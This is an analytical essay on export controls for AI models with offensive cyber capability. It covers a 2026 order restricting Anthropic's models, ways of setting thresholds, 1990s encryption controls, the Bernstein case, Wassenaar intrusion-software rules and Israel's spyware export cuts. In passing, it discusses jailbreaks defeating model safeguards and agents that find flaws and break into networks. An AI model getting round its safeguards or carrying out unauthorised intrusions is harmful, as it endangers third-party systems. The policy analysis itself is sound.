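# Export controls on AI models with offensive cyber capability: thresholds, licensing and the movement of development abroad

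## What an export control on an AI model restricts

An export control is a law that requires government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or persons. Governments apply these laws mainly to dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, such as machine tools, radar and advanced computer chips. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes these controls, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls most weapons exports under separate rules.

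Some AI models now have offensive cyber capability, meaning they can find flaws in software, write code that exploits those flaws, and link such steps into an attack. Whether export law can or should cover these models became a practical question in June 2026, when BIS ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it. The regulations were developed around the transfer of an identifiable thing from one party to another, so they do not easily fit a model that stays on its maker's computers and answers questions over the internet.

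### Export, licence, deemed export and end use

Anything that goes from the United States to a foreign destination is an export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls*, a booklet for newcomers last revised in 2010. An engineer who e-mails schematics to a customer in Brazil has exported them, as has one who reads the same details out over the telephone. The transfer is an export even if the recipient pays nothing or is a subsidiary of the engineer's own firm.

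A licence is the government's permission for a controlled transfer, and most exports need none. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The booklet uses a polygraph as an example. The Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that BIS controls, includes polygraphs under the code 3A981, with crime control as the reason. A chart of countries then shows that a polygraph needs a licence for Honduras but not for Iceland, unless the buyer or the purpose gives cause for concern. Even when the chart calls for a licence, a licence exception (a standing permission for certain kinds of transfer) may allow the export without one.

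Otherwise, the exporter applies to BIS for a license. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the audit office of Congress, describes this process and the procedure for escalating disagreements. It also notes that the United States might deny an item to an adversary but allow an ally to have it. Because export controls are designed to treat recipients differently, they work only if the exporter knows who the recipient is.

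A deemed export is the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person within the United States. The definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, expressly excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. In the standard example, given in the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, someone in the United States passes infrared-camera technology to a Chinese national who is also in the country, and the law may treat that as a transfer to China. The destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as a British recipient, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*. The rule exempts American green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but it covers foreign students, visiting researchers and technical experts without that status.

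End-use controls can require a licence for items that do not need one under the control list and country chart. Tongele, Johnson and colleagues call them "catch-all" controls in *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides. For example, a company can normally ship an ordinary pump without a licence. But under the eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, it needs one if it knows that the buyer will use the pump in developing a nuclear explosive, unless the destination is on a list of exempt countries. BIS can also tell one company that a particular transfer needs a licence. It may do so orally, with written notice to follow within two working days. The written notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, with no public rule or comment period.

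### Weights, outputs and access

The first question about a control on an AI model is what it restricts. Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks "What exactly is the export?" and lists the weights, inference (the computation that produces an answer) and the capability itself as candidates. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a more workable division: the weights, the dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. The choice matters because each option affects different people.

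Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export law because they are an actual item of technology. A company that sent a copy to a data centre abroad would be exporting it much as it would any other file. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect foreign customers, who use the model through a website or an API, a connection that carries requests in and answers out, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. It would affect the company's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein thinks this could be counterproductive in the short term, because some of those employees may be the researchers the company needs to fix whatever worried the government. In the long term, it would make foreign talent hard to recruit.

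Any control on weights would also have a large gap, because "published" software falls outside the EAR. Part 734 treats software as published if its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for instance by posting it on the internet. On a plain reading, that includes most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the control would apply only to companies that keep their weights private. BIS could presumably write an exception to keep published weights under control, as it has done for some encryption software and for files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun, but this would not bring back copies that people had already downloaded.

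A control on outputs would restrict particular answers, such as working exploit code. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers what a model writes about, for example, controlled software for conducting cyberattacks. Most users would not notice the control, but it would burden those who ask for such material, including those with good reasons, and the provider, which would have to recognise a forbidden answer before sending it. The control would depend on the model's safeguards: the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past them. If jailbreaks are easy, a government can argue that only a complete cut-off will prevent the outputs from being exported, and the two sides in June 2026 disagreed about how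 easy they were. Outputs are also difficult to control legally because they do not exist until somebody asks for them. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that BIS itself does not consider merely potential access to controlled information to be a release of it.

The broadest option is to control remote access, meaning any use of a model that stays on its provider's computers. This reaches every foreign customer, whatever they use the model for, and if the control extends to deemed exports, it also reaches foreign nationals inside the country. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that a new user of a cloud model supplies an e-mail address and fills in a form that does not ask for nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. A provider that cannot identify which users the control covers has to shut out all of them, as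 Anthropic did. Once domestic access resumes, an American can still put a question to the model and forward the answer abroad.

It is doubtful that remote use of a model counts as an export. A foreign customer who types a question and reads the reply receives neither the weights nor the source code. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software as a service, where the program runs on the seller's machines. The House of Representatives therefore passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access. If BIS has concluded that it already has this power, the consequences go well beyond AI laboratories. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that BIS could then claim jurisdiction over a wide range of dealings with foreign persons that dual-use controls have never covered.

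### Attackers, defenders and agents

Choosing an object of control still leaves the problem of separating harmful use from useful work. The person who maintains a hospital's network and the person who wants to break into it both start by looking for flaws. The defender may also write an exploit, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps to decide which repair comes first. Their work differs at the next step, when the defender patches the flaw and the attacker uses it to break in. Even people who have seen the same piece of work can disagree about whether it is harmful. Hoefer reports that officials took the episode behind the June order for an alarming jailbreak, while at least one security researcher who had examined it thought it looked like defensive research.

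End-use controls are meant for items that have both good and bad purposes, but they depend on what the exporter knows. A pump manufacturer has a purchase order and a delivery address, and can ask what the buyer's factory makes. The provider of an AI model has an account name and a prompt, and a prompt such as "find the vulnerabilities in this code" is the same whoever types it. Providers can verify some customers and watch for suspicious patterns of use, but that is a different business from letting anyone register.

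Agents make the problem harder. If a model only answers questions, the user still needs skill and time to turn the answers into an attack. An agent is a model set up to plan and carry out many steps with software tools and little human direction. It can read a program's code, test a suspected flaw, and revise the exploit and try again if it fails. This removes much of the expert labour that used to limit how many targets one attacker could work on and how many programs a defender could check.

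A control on a model's outputs may not cover what an agent does. Suppose an agent running on a provider's servers breaks into a third party's network and sends a two-line report to the user who directed it. The user has received no exploit code, so a control written for files of code might not apply, even though the harm is greater than if the model had only supplied the code. A control on access would cover this case. This is probably the best argument for controlling access, but such a control would also apply to every harmless user.

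### Proxy, absolute and incremental thresholds

An export control needs a threshold because no government wants to license every chatbot. The easiest kind to apply is a proxy for capability, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as setting the frontier at 10^26 operations. A developer knows this number before anyone has tested the model, which makes it convenient for planning and audits. However, two models with the same training compute can differ widely in how well they break into computers, depending on what their developers trained them to do.

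The alternative is to test for the capability directly, using either an absolute or an incremental threshold. A model meets an absolute threshold when it has a listed capability, whatever else is available. It meets an incremental threshold only when it adds materially to what an adversary can already obtain. For example, a new American model and a foreign open-weight model might both be able to turn a published software flaw into a working exploit within an hour. If that capability is listed, the American model would need a licence under an absolute threshold but not under an incremental one.

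Hoefer calls the two rules "capability-based" and "incremental-risk" and thinks there is a serious argument for each. The argument for the incremental-risk rule is that controlling something already widespread burdens American firms and their allies while denying very little to a determined adversary. This rule keeps controls rare and applies them to abilities that are really new. The argument for the capability-based rule is that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so a government that waits for proof of novelty may get it after the damage has become permanent. The drawback of acting early is that the controls could cover too much, since nearly every frontier model can do something that an official could describe as sensitive.

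The strength of the second argument seems to depend on what is being restricted, though Hoefer does not make this connection. The argument is strongest for weights, because nobody can recall a copy once it has left the developer's control. It also applies to exploit code, at least until defenders patch the flaw. It is much weaker for remote access, which the provider can withdraw at any time. The main objection to this last point is distillation, in which a developer trains a second model on the answers of the first. A few months of access might therefore leave behind a foreign model that no American order can shut down. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a fear of this sort helped prompt the June order.

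An incremental threshold is also harder to apply than an absolute one. For an absolute threshold, an agency needs a list of capabilities and access to the model. For an incremental one, it also needs current knowledge of what every other model in the world can do, including foreign and open-weight models. Hoefer questions whether the agencies have that knowledge, and expects them to prefer the absolute threshold because it is easier to apply, whether or not it is the right one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major laboratories, but Hoefer finds no published standard that connects its findings to consequences.

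An absolute threshold stays fixed while models improve, so it will cover more of them every year, eventually including ordinary ones, unless someone revises the list. An incremental threshold moves with the frontier, and the ground for the control disappears once there is foreign availability, meaning a comparable product outside the government's reach. One side effect is that the first company to reach a capability is restricted, while competitors who reach it later may not be.

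A government that wants to control an AI model with offensive cyber capability, whether by statute or by a letter to one company, must decide what it is controlling and where to set the threshold. Someone must then measure whether a model crosses that threshold, and it matters whether this is the developer, a public institute or another company reporting a jailbreak. The government must also decide who may still have access. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Secretary let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Finally, the government must consider whether people abroad who are denied access will go without the capability or get it from someone else.

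## Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States regulated it as a weapon. Most cryptographic products were on the Munitions List, and companies had to apply to the State Department to sell them abroad. The government worried that American intelligence would no longer be able to read foreign messages. Unlike an AI model that can break into a network, a cipher is not itself a means of attack.

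The National Research Council (1996), in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded after talks with senior officials that the controls had two purposes. Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually deprive them of much of what they could intercept, and the first purpose was to delay that loss. The second was to monitor the industry, since a vendor seeking permission to export had to show the government what its product could do. The government's decisions on these requests also influenced what reached the market. President Clinton gave a further reason for the controls in a White House (1996) memorandum: international criminal organisations could use encryption in ways that endangered Americans at home and abroad.

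### Forty bits

The numerical threshold came from a July 1992 agreement between the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association to loosen the controls, as Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported. Mass-market programs that used either of two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, could now leave the Munitions List if their keys were 40 bits long. To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor a key and test data, and the product qualified if the vendor returned the data correctly encrypted.

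Key length matters because an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one after another. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and the attacker has to try half of them on average. At R keys per second, the average search takes 2^(n−1)/R seconds, and each added bit doubles that time. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated that $10,000 would buy 25 programmable chips that each tested 30 million keys per second, or 750 million together. A 40-bit key would then take 2^39/750,000,000 = 733 seconds, about 12 minutes. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 16 more bits, so it takes 2^16 = 65,536 times as long. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

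| Key length | Average search with $10,000 of 1995 chips |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 minutes |
| 41 bits | 24 minutes |
| 50 bits | 9 days |
| 56 bits | 1.5 years |
| 64 bits | 390 years |
| 90 bits | 26 billion years |

Key length had advantages as a threshold. It was part of a product's design, so a vendor knew in advance whether the product was within the limit, and the government could easily confirm it. But key length measured only a cipher's resistance to an attacker trying every key, and Blaze and colleagues noted that cryptographers consider it rash to assume that no faster attack exists. The protection provided by a given key length also fell over time. Computing power at a given price was doubling every 18 months, so a fixed limit lost the equivalent of one bit over each such period.

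By 1995 a 40-bit key offered hardly any protection. Two French students recovered one from Netscape's export software in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. A company or agency with $10 million for custom chips could recover one in 0.005 seconds. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for data in use at the time and 90 bits for new systems that had to last 20 years. They also pointed out that 128-bit encryption took little more computing than 40-bit encryption. Vendors made weak versions because of the law, not for any technical reason.

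Some vendors made one version for all customers. According to Tech Monitor, customers with offices in several countries wanted a single product that worked in all of them, and Microsoft responded by using weaker cryptography. Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, explored a scheme called differential work factor, which gives the government part of each key so that it has fewer possible keys to search than anyone else.

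### Key recovery in return for permission

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of encryption exports move from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all nonmilitary cryptography from the Munitions List. This should have been a large concession, because for ordinary dual-use goods the law required Commerce to consider foreign availability and allowed exporters to challenge a refusal before a judge.

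Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, determined that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and suspended the foreign-availability rules for encryption. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products but was not required to, so the control threshold did not have to change when comparable products were available abroad. Clinton added that the facts about foreign availability could not be put before the public or a court without exposing classified information, which made the judgement very hard to challenge.

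The new rules offered exporters a trade. Under a key-recovery system, the user's company or an outside agent keeps the means to decrypt, so that officials with legal authority can read the data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out what each kind of product needed (the Bureau is now BIS):

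- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could go out after a single review, which might take as little as seven days.
- Products with key recovery could use a new licence exception, KMI, after one review, if the exporter named a recovery agent that the Bureau found satisfactory.
- Products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery could use the same exception until the end of 1998, but only if the company filed a plan for building or marketing recoverable products. The Bureau checked progress against the plan every six months, and could end the permission.
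- Anything else required an individual licence for every country except Canada.

Key length was therefore no longer the only test, because a company could sell stronger encryption abroad if it helped to build a system the government wanted. Netscape and Digital Equipment were among those that agreed, but many others objected. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) summarises comments from 45 parties, several of whom complained that licences took longer than they had under the State Department. Under the earlier system, an exporter with permission for thirty countries had needed only a letter to add another. The Commerce Department required a new application, until the 1998 rule restored the letter for one type of licence.

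In September 1998 the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, which advised the Commerce Department, reported how long licensing delays lasted. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprints its findings. In 1995 the State Department had approved routine applications in less than a week on average. Under Commerce's licensing process, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) each had 30 days to review an application and often took 90. Some foreign buyers allowed only 30 days for bids and wanted assurance of a licence, so American firms lost the business. The subcommittee also thought that key recovery was hurting the reputation of American products, because foreign competitors and governments told customers that all American products had a back door.

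The 56-bit limit was also failing. In 1998 a machine that cost about $250,000 broke a DES key by searching through the possible keys. That September the Bureau allowed the export of products with keys of any length to banks and financial institutions in listed countries, without requiring a key-recovery plan.

### The liberalisation of 2000 and the licence exception

The general relaxation of controls followed a White House announcement in September 1999. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users outside the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. To use the revised licence exception, called ENC, an exporter submitted its product for a technical review. It could ship to non-government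 users thirty days after the Bureau received a complete request, unless told otherwise. Exporters still needed a licence to sell to foreign governments, except for retail products, which they could sell to anyone outside the seven countries. Some exporters then had to report their sales.

American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review, which removed most of the deemed-export problem. Anyone could post open source code on the internet after e-mailing the Bureau its address or a copy. The Bureau accepted that people in the seven countries might download the code, and said posting it would not count as knowingly exporting to those countries.

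After 2000, key length mattered much less than who the customer was and whether the government had seen the product. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration loosened the licence exception further by dropping the 30-day wait and the special treatment of governments for the European Union and eight other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security added more favoured countries in *Encryption Simplification* (Federal Register, 2008) and abolished the key-recovery exception as obsolete. The policy that produced the licence exception has ended, but the exception remains and still gives the government an early look at some products.

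### Bernstein and the licensing of source code

While industry bargained over key lengths, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's power to license code at all. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the code, a set of instructions in plain English, and the paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued.

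Bernstein also wrote Snuffle to make a political point. The regulations controlled ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into a cipher. The code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

Bernstein won in the district court, first against the State Department and then, after the transfer of encryption controls, against Commerce. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him, two to one. The majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999) begins with the claim that source code is expression. People write it for other people to read, and a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. Cryptographers use it much as economists use graphs, to state an idea precisely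 enough for others to test. Requiring them to get permission before publishing it is therefore a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional.

Courts can uphold such a rule only if it sets a short deadline for the censor's decision, provides quick review by a judge, and makes the government go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules did none of this. Officials asked only whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the case to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

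The government replied that it was controlling what the code did rather than the ideas in it. Judge Fletcher thought this argument was too broad, because almost any text might one day direct a computer. Judge Nelson, dissenting, compared source code to the parts of a machine, because most people who receive it want to encrypt their messages rather than discuss the method. He also noted that the rules did not restrict printed articles, even when they contained the same code. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him, without striking them down for everyone. Judge Bright joined the majority but agreed with Nelson that source code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role.

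Fletcher did not hold that all software is speech, and much of the opinion concerned defects that the government could have fixed by adding deadlines and judicial review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on September 30, 1999, after its judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The larger panel never ruled. The January 2000 rules removed most of what Bernstein objected to, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003, so the Ninth Circuit left no precedent for disputes about other kinds of software, including AI models.

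### Foreign products and American firms abroad

Industry's main practical objection was that controls would move business overseas. The best-known attempt to measure this is a June 1999 survey by Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University and the security company NAI Labs. They updated a database that another firm, Trusted Information Systems, had kept from 1993 to 1997. In about three weeks, they posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. The web search produced most of the new entries.

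The survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, and Germany had 104. At least 167 of the foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES. The survey rated foreign products as comparable in quality to American ones on average.

These counts show that a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption could get it, but they are much weaker evidence that American controls caused the growth in foreign products. The survey did not record how many copies each product sold or update the American list, which had 963 products in 1997, so it cannot show whether foreign producers were gaining on American ones. Some of the increase came from more thorough searching. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a single company. Internet commerce was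 also growing everywhere and would have created demand for encryption under any export policy. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The subcommittee, although critical of the controls, warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure their effect.

The individual cases are better evidence, because in some of them the connection is visible. Brokat, a German company, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers limited to 40 bits. Without the limit, banks would have had little reason to buy it. In about four years Brokat grew to 250 employees and held half of the European internet banking market. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The subcommittee concluded that American firms could lose sales of larger applications because the encryption in them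 was weak.

American companies also went abroad. According to Hoffman and colleagues, PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. Other firms arranged for foreign partners to add encryption to American applications, which was legally risky but not in itself forbidden. The subcommittee named German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies among the beneficiaries.

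The controls probably caused this relocation, although nobody measured how much of the industry moved. The relocation does not show that expertise left the United States. Hoffman and colleagues argued that expertise was already widespread, and pointed out that 10 of the 15 designs submitted for the American government's next encryption standard came from abroad. The controls seem to have determined where firms did some of their work, and to have given foreign rivals customers they would otherwise have had to win from American firms.

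### What delay gained and what it cost

The strongest evidence that export controls somewhat delayed the spread of strong encryption comes from a January 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues quote. The study found that American software still dominated world markets, so the limit on American exports determined how strong many foreigners' encryption was. It also found that the controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of their general-purpose software. For about eight years, then, a large share of the world's ordinary users had encryption that an intelligence agency could break almost at once.

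The controls were less likely to affect people who had a particular reason to hide their communications. They could buy one of the foreign products or type in source code from a printed book, which the rules did not restrict. The value of the delay depends on how many people whose messages the NSA wanted to read were using weak software, and the government has never published that information.

Some of the harm from these controls appeared only in 2015. The 1992 conditions had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a shared secret. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table, because there are shortcuts for breaking them.) Programmers built an export mode with these short keys into the software that secures websites, and many servers still supported it fifteen years after the law stopped requiring it. Researchers disclosed two attacks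 that exploited this mode, FREAK in March 2015 and Logjam in May. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the server used its export mode. The attacker could then break the short key, which took hours of rented computing for FREAK, and read or change the traffic. Logjam affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains. American users were also exposed, because their browsers and servers ran the same code.

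## Controls on intrusion software and spyware since 2013

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, added hacking tools to its control list. This was the first time an international export control list had covered them by name. Britain and France had proposed the change, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States update*, after campaign groups warned that repressive governments were using commercial software to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters. The Arrangement had 41 members in 2015, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union.

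Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree changes by consensus each December, and each government then writes them into its own law. The Arrangement is not a treaty and cannot grant or refuse a licence. Governments have a lot of room to interpret what they agree, and Britain and the United States drew very different rules from the 2013 text.

### What the entries control

The entries depend on the term "intrusion software", which means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. The definition covers phone spyware and many exploits but excludes debuggers and reverse engineering tools.

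The Wassenaar list does not control intrusion software itself. It controls three things that people use to make or run it:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software specially designed for the same purposes
- technology for developing intrusion software

Suppose a police force buys a system for breaking into phones. The control list covers the console that sends a program to the suspect's phone and collects the data, as well as the know-how for writing the next version of the program. It does not cover the program itself, which is the intrusion software. If it did, anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would be exporting a controlled item.

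The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that these entries do not cover unpublished, ready-to-run exploits, although the State Department's rules may cover military ones.

These controls produce odd results for an AI model that writes exploits. An exploit in the model's answer is uncontrolled, but an explanation of how to develop one may be controlled technology unless it is already public. This is so even though a novice could use the exploit immediately and would need some skill to use the explanation. The model itself would be controlled only if someone had "specially designed or modified" it to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. The controls set no threshold of capability, so a general-purpose model that learned to write exploits as part of broader training probably does not qualify, however good it is at writing them. A version that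 a company had trained further for this work might. An agent with tools for delivering exploits and directing them inside a target's network comes closest to the systems on the list.

Remote access is another gap in the controls. BIS was asked about an American security professional who uses software on a server in the United States to test a foreign client's network. It answered that this is not an export and that the EAR do not control services. The same reasoning seems to apply when foreign customers use an AI model that stays on its provider's servers, though BIS was not asked about that case.

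### The 2015 proposal

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft rule on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring licences for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than one for exports to or for the American government. BIS said it would look favourably on some applications, including those for most foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It would presume denial for any item that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. BIS could also ask applicants for source code.

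The draft covered a lot of defensive work. BIS counted penetration-testing products among the controlled systems, although companies use them to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. It also classed any "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology, which describes much of what security researchers do.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds an unknown flaw in a router made by a private company in Germany and reports it to the company in confidence. The report includes an exploit that proves the flaw and explains how the exploit gets past the router's protections. Under the 2013 Wassenaar text, the exploit was uncontrolled, but the explanation was arguably controlled technology, and the text had no exemption for reports meant to get a flaw fixed. Under the American draft, the researcher would have needed a licence to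 send the explanation to Germany, and BIS might have presumed against granting one because the flaw was a zero-day. Publishing the whole report online would have needed no licence, since published information is outside the EAR, so the draft put the heavier burden on the more responsible way of reporting a flaw.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that the American draft could be read to cover exploits and vulnerability reports. Wassenaar did not require this, it pointed out, and Britain's version of the controls did not try to cover either. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the draft lacked clear protection for research. Companies worried more about the burden of licensing, which the law firm Steptoe called potentially prohibitive in its briefing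 *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule*.

The proposed rule posed a particular difficulty for security teams, which are often international. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company would have needed a licence to share controlled research with an Indian colleague in its own California office. A multinational would also have needed one to send its testing tools to a subsidiary in France. BIS expected to issue broad licences for such cases, but it admitted that it did not know how the proposed rule would affect businesses and asked them for information.

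The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2015 proposed rule on intrusion software received almost 300 comments. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarised the three main complaints: the entries described the wrong items, the licensing burden on legitimate transactions was heavy and unnecessary, and the control on technology could cripple research. Security experts raised much the same concern about the effect on defenders in their 2026 letter on the order against Anthropic's models.

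### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 rule

BIS decided that the problem lay in the Wassenaar text, so amending its own draft would not be enough. American officials renegotiated the text in 2016 and 2017, and the Arrangement published the new version in December 2017. It refers to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it, which narrowed the entries towards tools that an attacker would use. It also excludes products that only deliver ordinary software updates and exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

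Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. The Texan researcher's explanation now qualifies, because the German company is responsible for its own router. The explanation would not qualify if it were sent to a foreign broker who buys and resells flaws. The broker could still buy the exploit alone without a licence under these entries, although an embargo or the munitions rules might forbid the sale.

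The American rule followed on 21 October 2021, more than six years after the first draft. It put the revised entries on the Commerce Control List and created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). For tools and technology related to intrusion software, ACE worked as follows when BIS published it:

| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
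| A government body in a country that raises security, proliferation or arms-embargo concerns | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in a country of national security concern or under an arms embargo, such as China | Only if it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or American subsidiary, or if the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
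| Most others | Yes |

Exporters cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. Most deemed exports to private employees qualify for ACE, which removed much of the difficulty for international teams. As with encryption after 2000, the licence requirement now depends mainly on the recipient.

The researcher in Texas needs no licence under this rule. BIS said so directly in its 2022 answers about a private report to a foreign vendor, including the exploit and the explanation. The exemption for the explanation applies even if the recipient is a government. A tool that delivers the exploit may need a licence, depending on who receives it. The researcher could send one to a private Chinese manufacturer under ACE to help it repair its router, but would need a licence to send it to a Chinese government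 agency for the same purpose.

BIS estimated that the rule would add 170 licence applications a year, which would take about 84 hours to fill in and cost $2,520 in total. These figures leave out legal advice and the time spent waiting for an answer. BIS had no trade records for the new entries, so it assumed that 0.03 per cent of shipments would need a licence. It was probably right that few exporters would have to apply, but largely because the exemptions and ACE had removed most ordinary security work from licensing.

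### Israel shortens its list

The British and French proposals targeted spyware, whose makers can move easily because they need little equipment. But spyware makers depend on vulnerability researchers, people who can find flaws in well-defended phones, and one former Israeli intelligence official thought Israel had perhaps a few dozen of them.

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but formally follows its dual-use controls, according to *Repression Diplomacy* (2021), a report by the campaign group Who Profits. An agency of Israel's Defense Ministry licenses spyware exports and does not publish its decisions. Israel Hayom's *Israel eases rules on cyber weapons exports despite criticism* (2019) reported that the ministry had relaxed its rules in about 2018. In July 2021, journalists around the world revealed that Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group,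 had been used against reporters, activists and officials. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* reports that the revelations prompted Israel to review its policy.

In early November 2021, Israel's defence ministry cut the list of approved destinations for cyber exports from 102 countries to 37. Orbach (2021) published the new list in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*. It consisted mainly of European countries, with the United States, Canada, India, Japan and a few others. Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, all of which had reportedly bought NSO's tools, were not on it. Companies could still sell to unlisted countries with a special licence, according to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*.

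The effect of this cut is hard to isolate because, in the same month, BIS put NSO and its Israeli competitor Candiru on the Entity List, which prevents American companies from supplying them without a licence. Industry sources in JNS's *How the US precipitated Israel's offensive cyber collapse*, a sympathetic account from 2025, say the legal restriction mattered less than the stigma, which drove away customers and staff. They also believe the ministry shortened its list to placate Washington. The ministry gave no reason, and The Record mentions another possible cause, French anger over the possible use of Pegasus against President Macron.

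### Who moved, and why

QuaDream, an NSO competitor based in Ramat Gan, provides the most direct evidence that the shorter list hurt the industry. In March 2023 it told a labour court that the cut from 102 countries to 37 had caused "a severe financial crisis in the entire industry", the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported. A month later it told its remaining employees that it was about to close. The company was defending itself in court against a former employee's claim, so it had a reason to blame the regulator. It also mentioned an unexplained business setback in November 2022, and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had exposed its customers a week before it closed.

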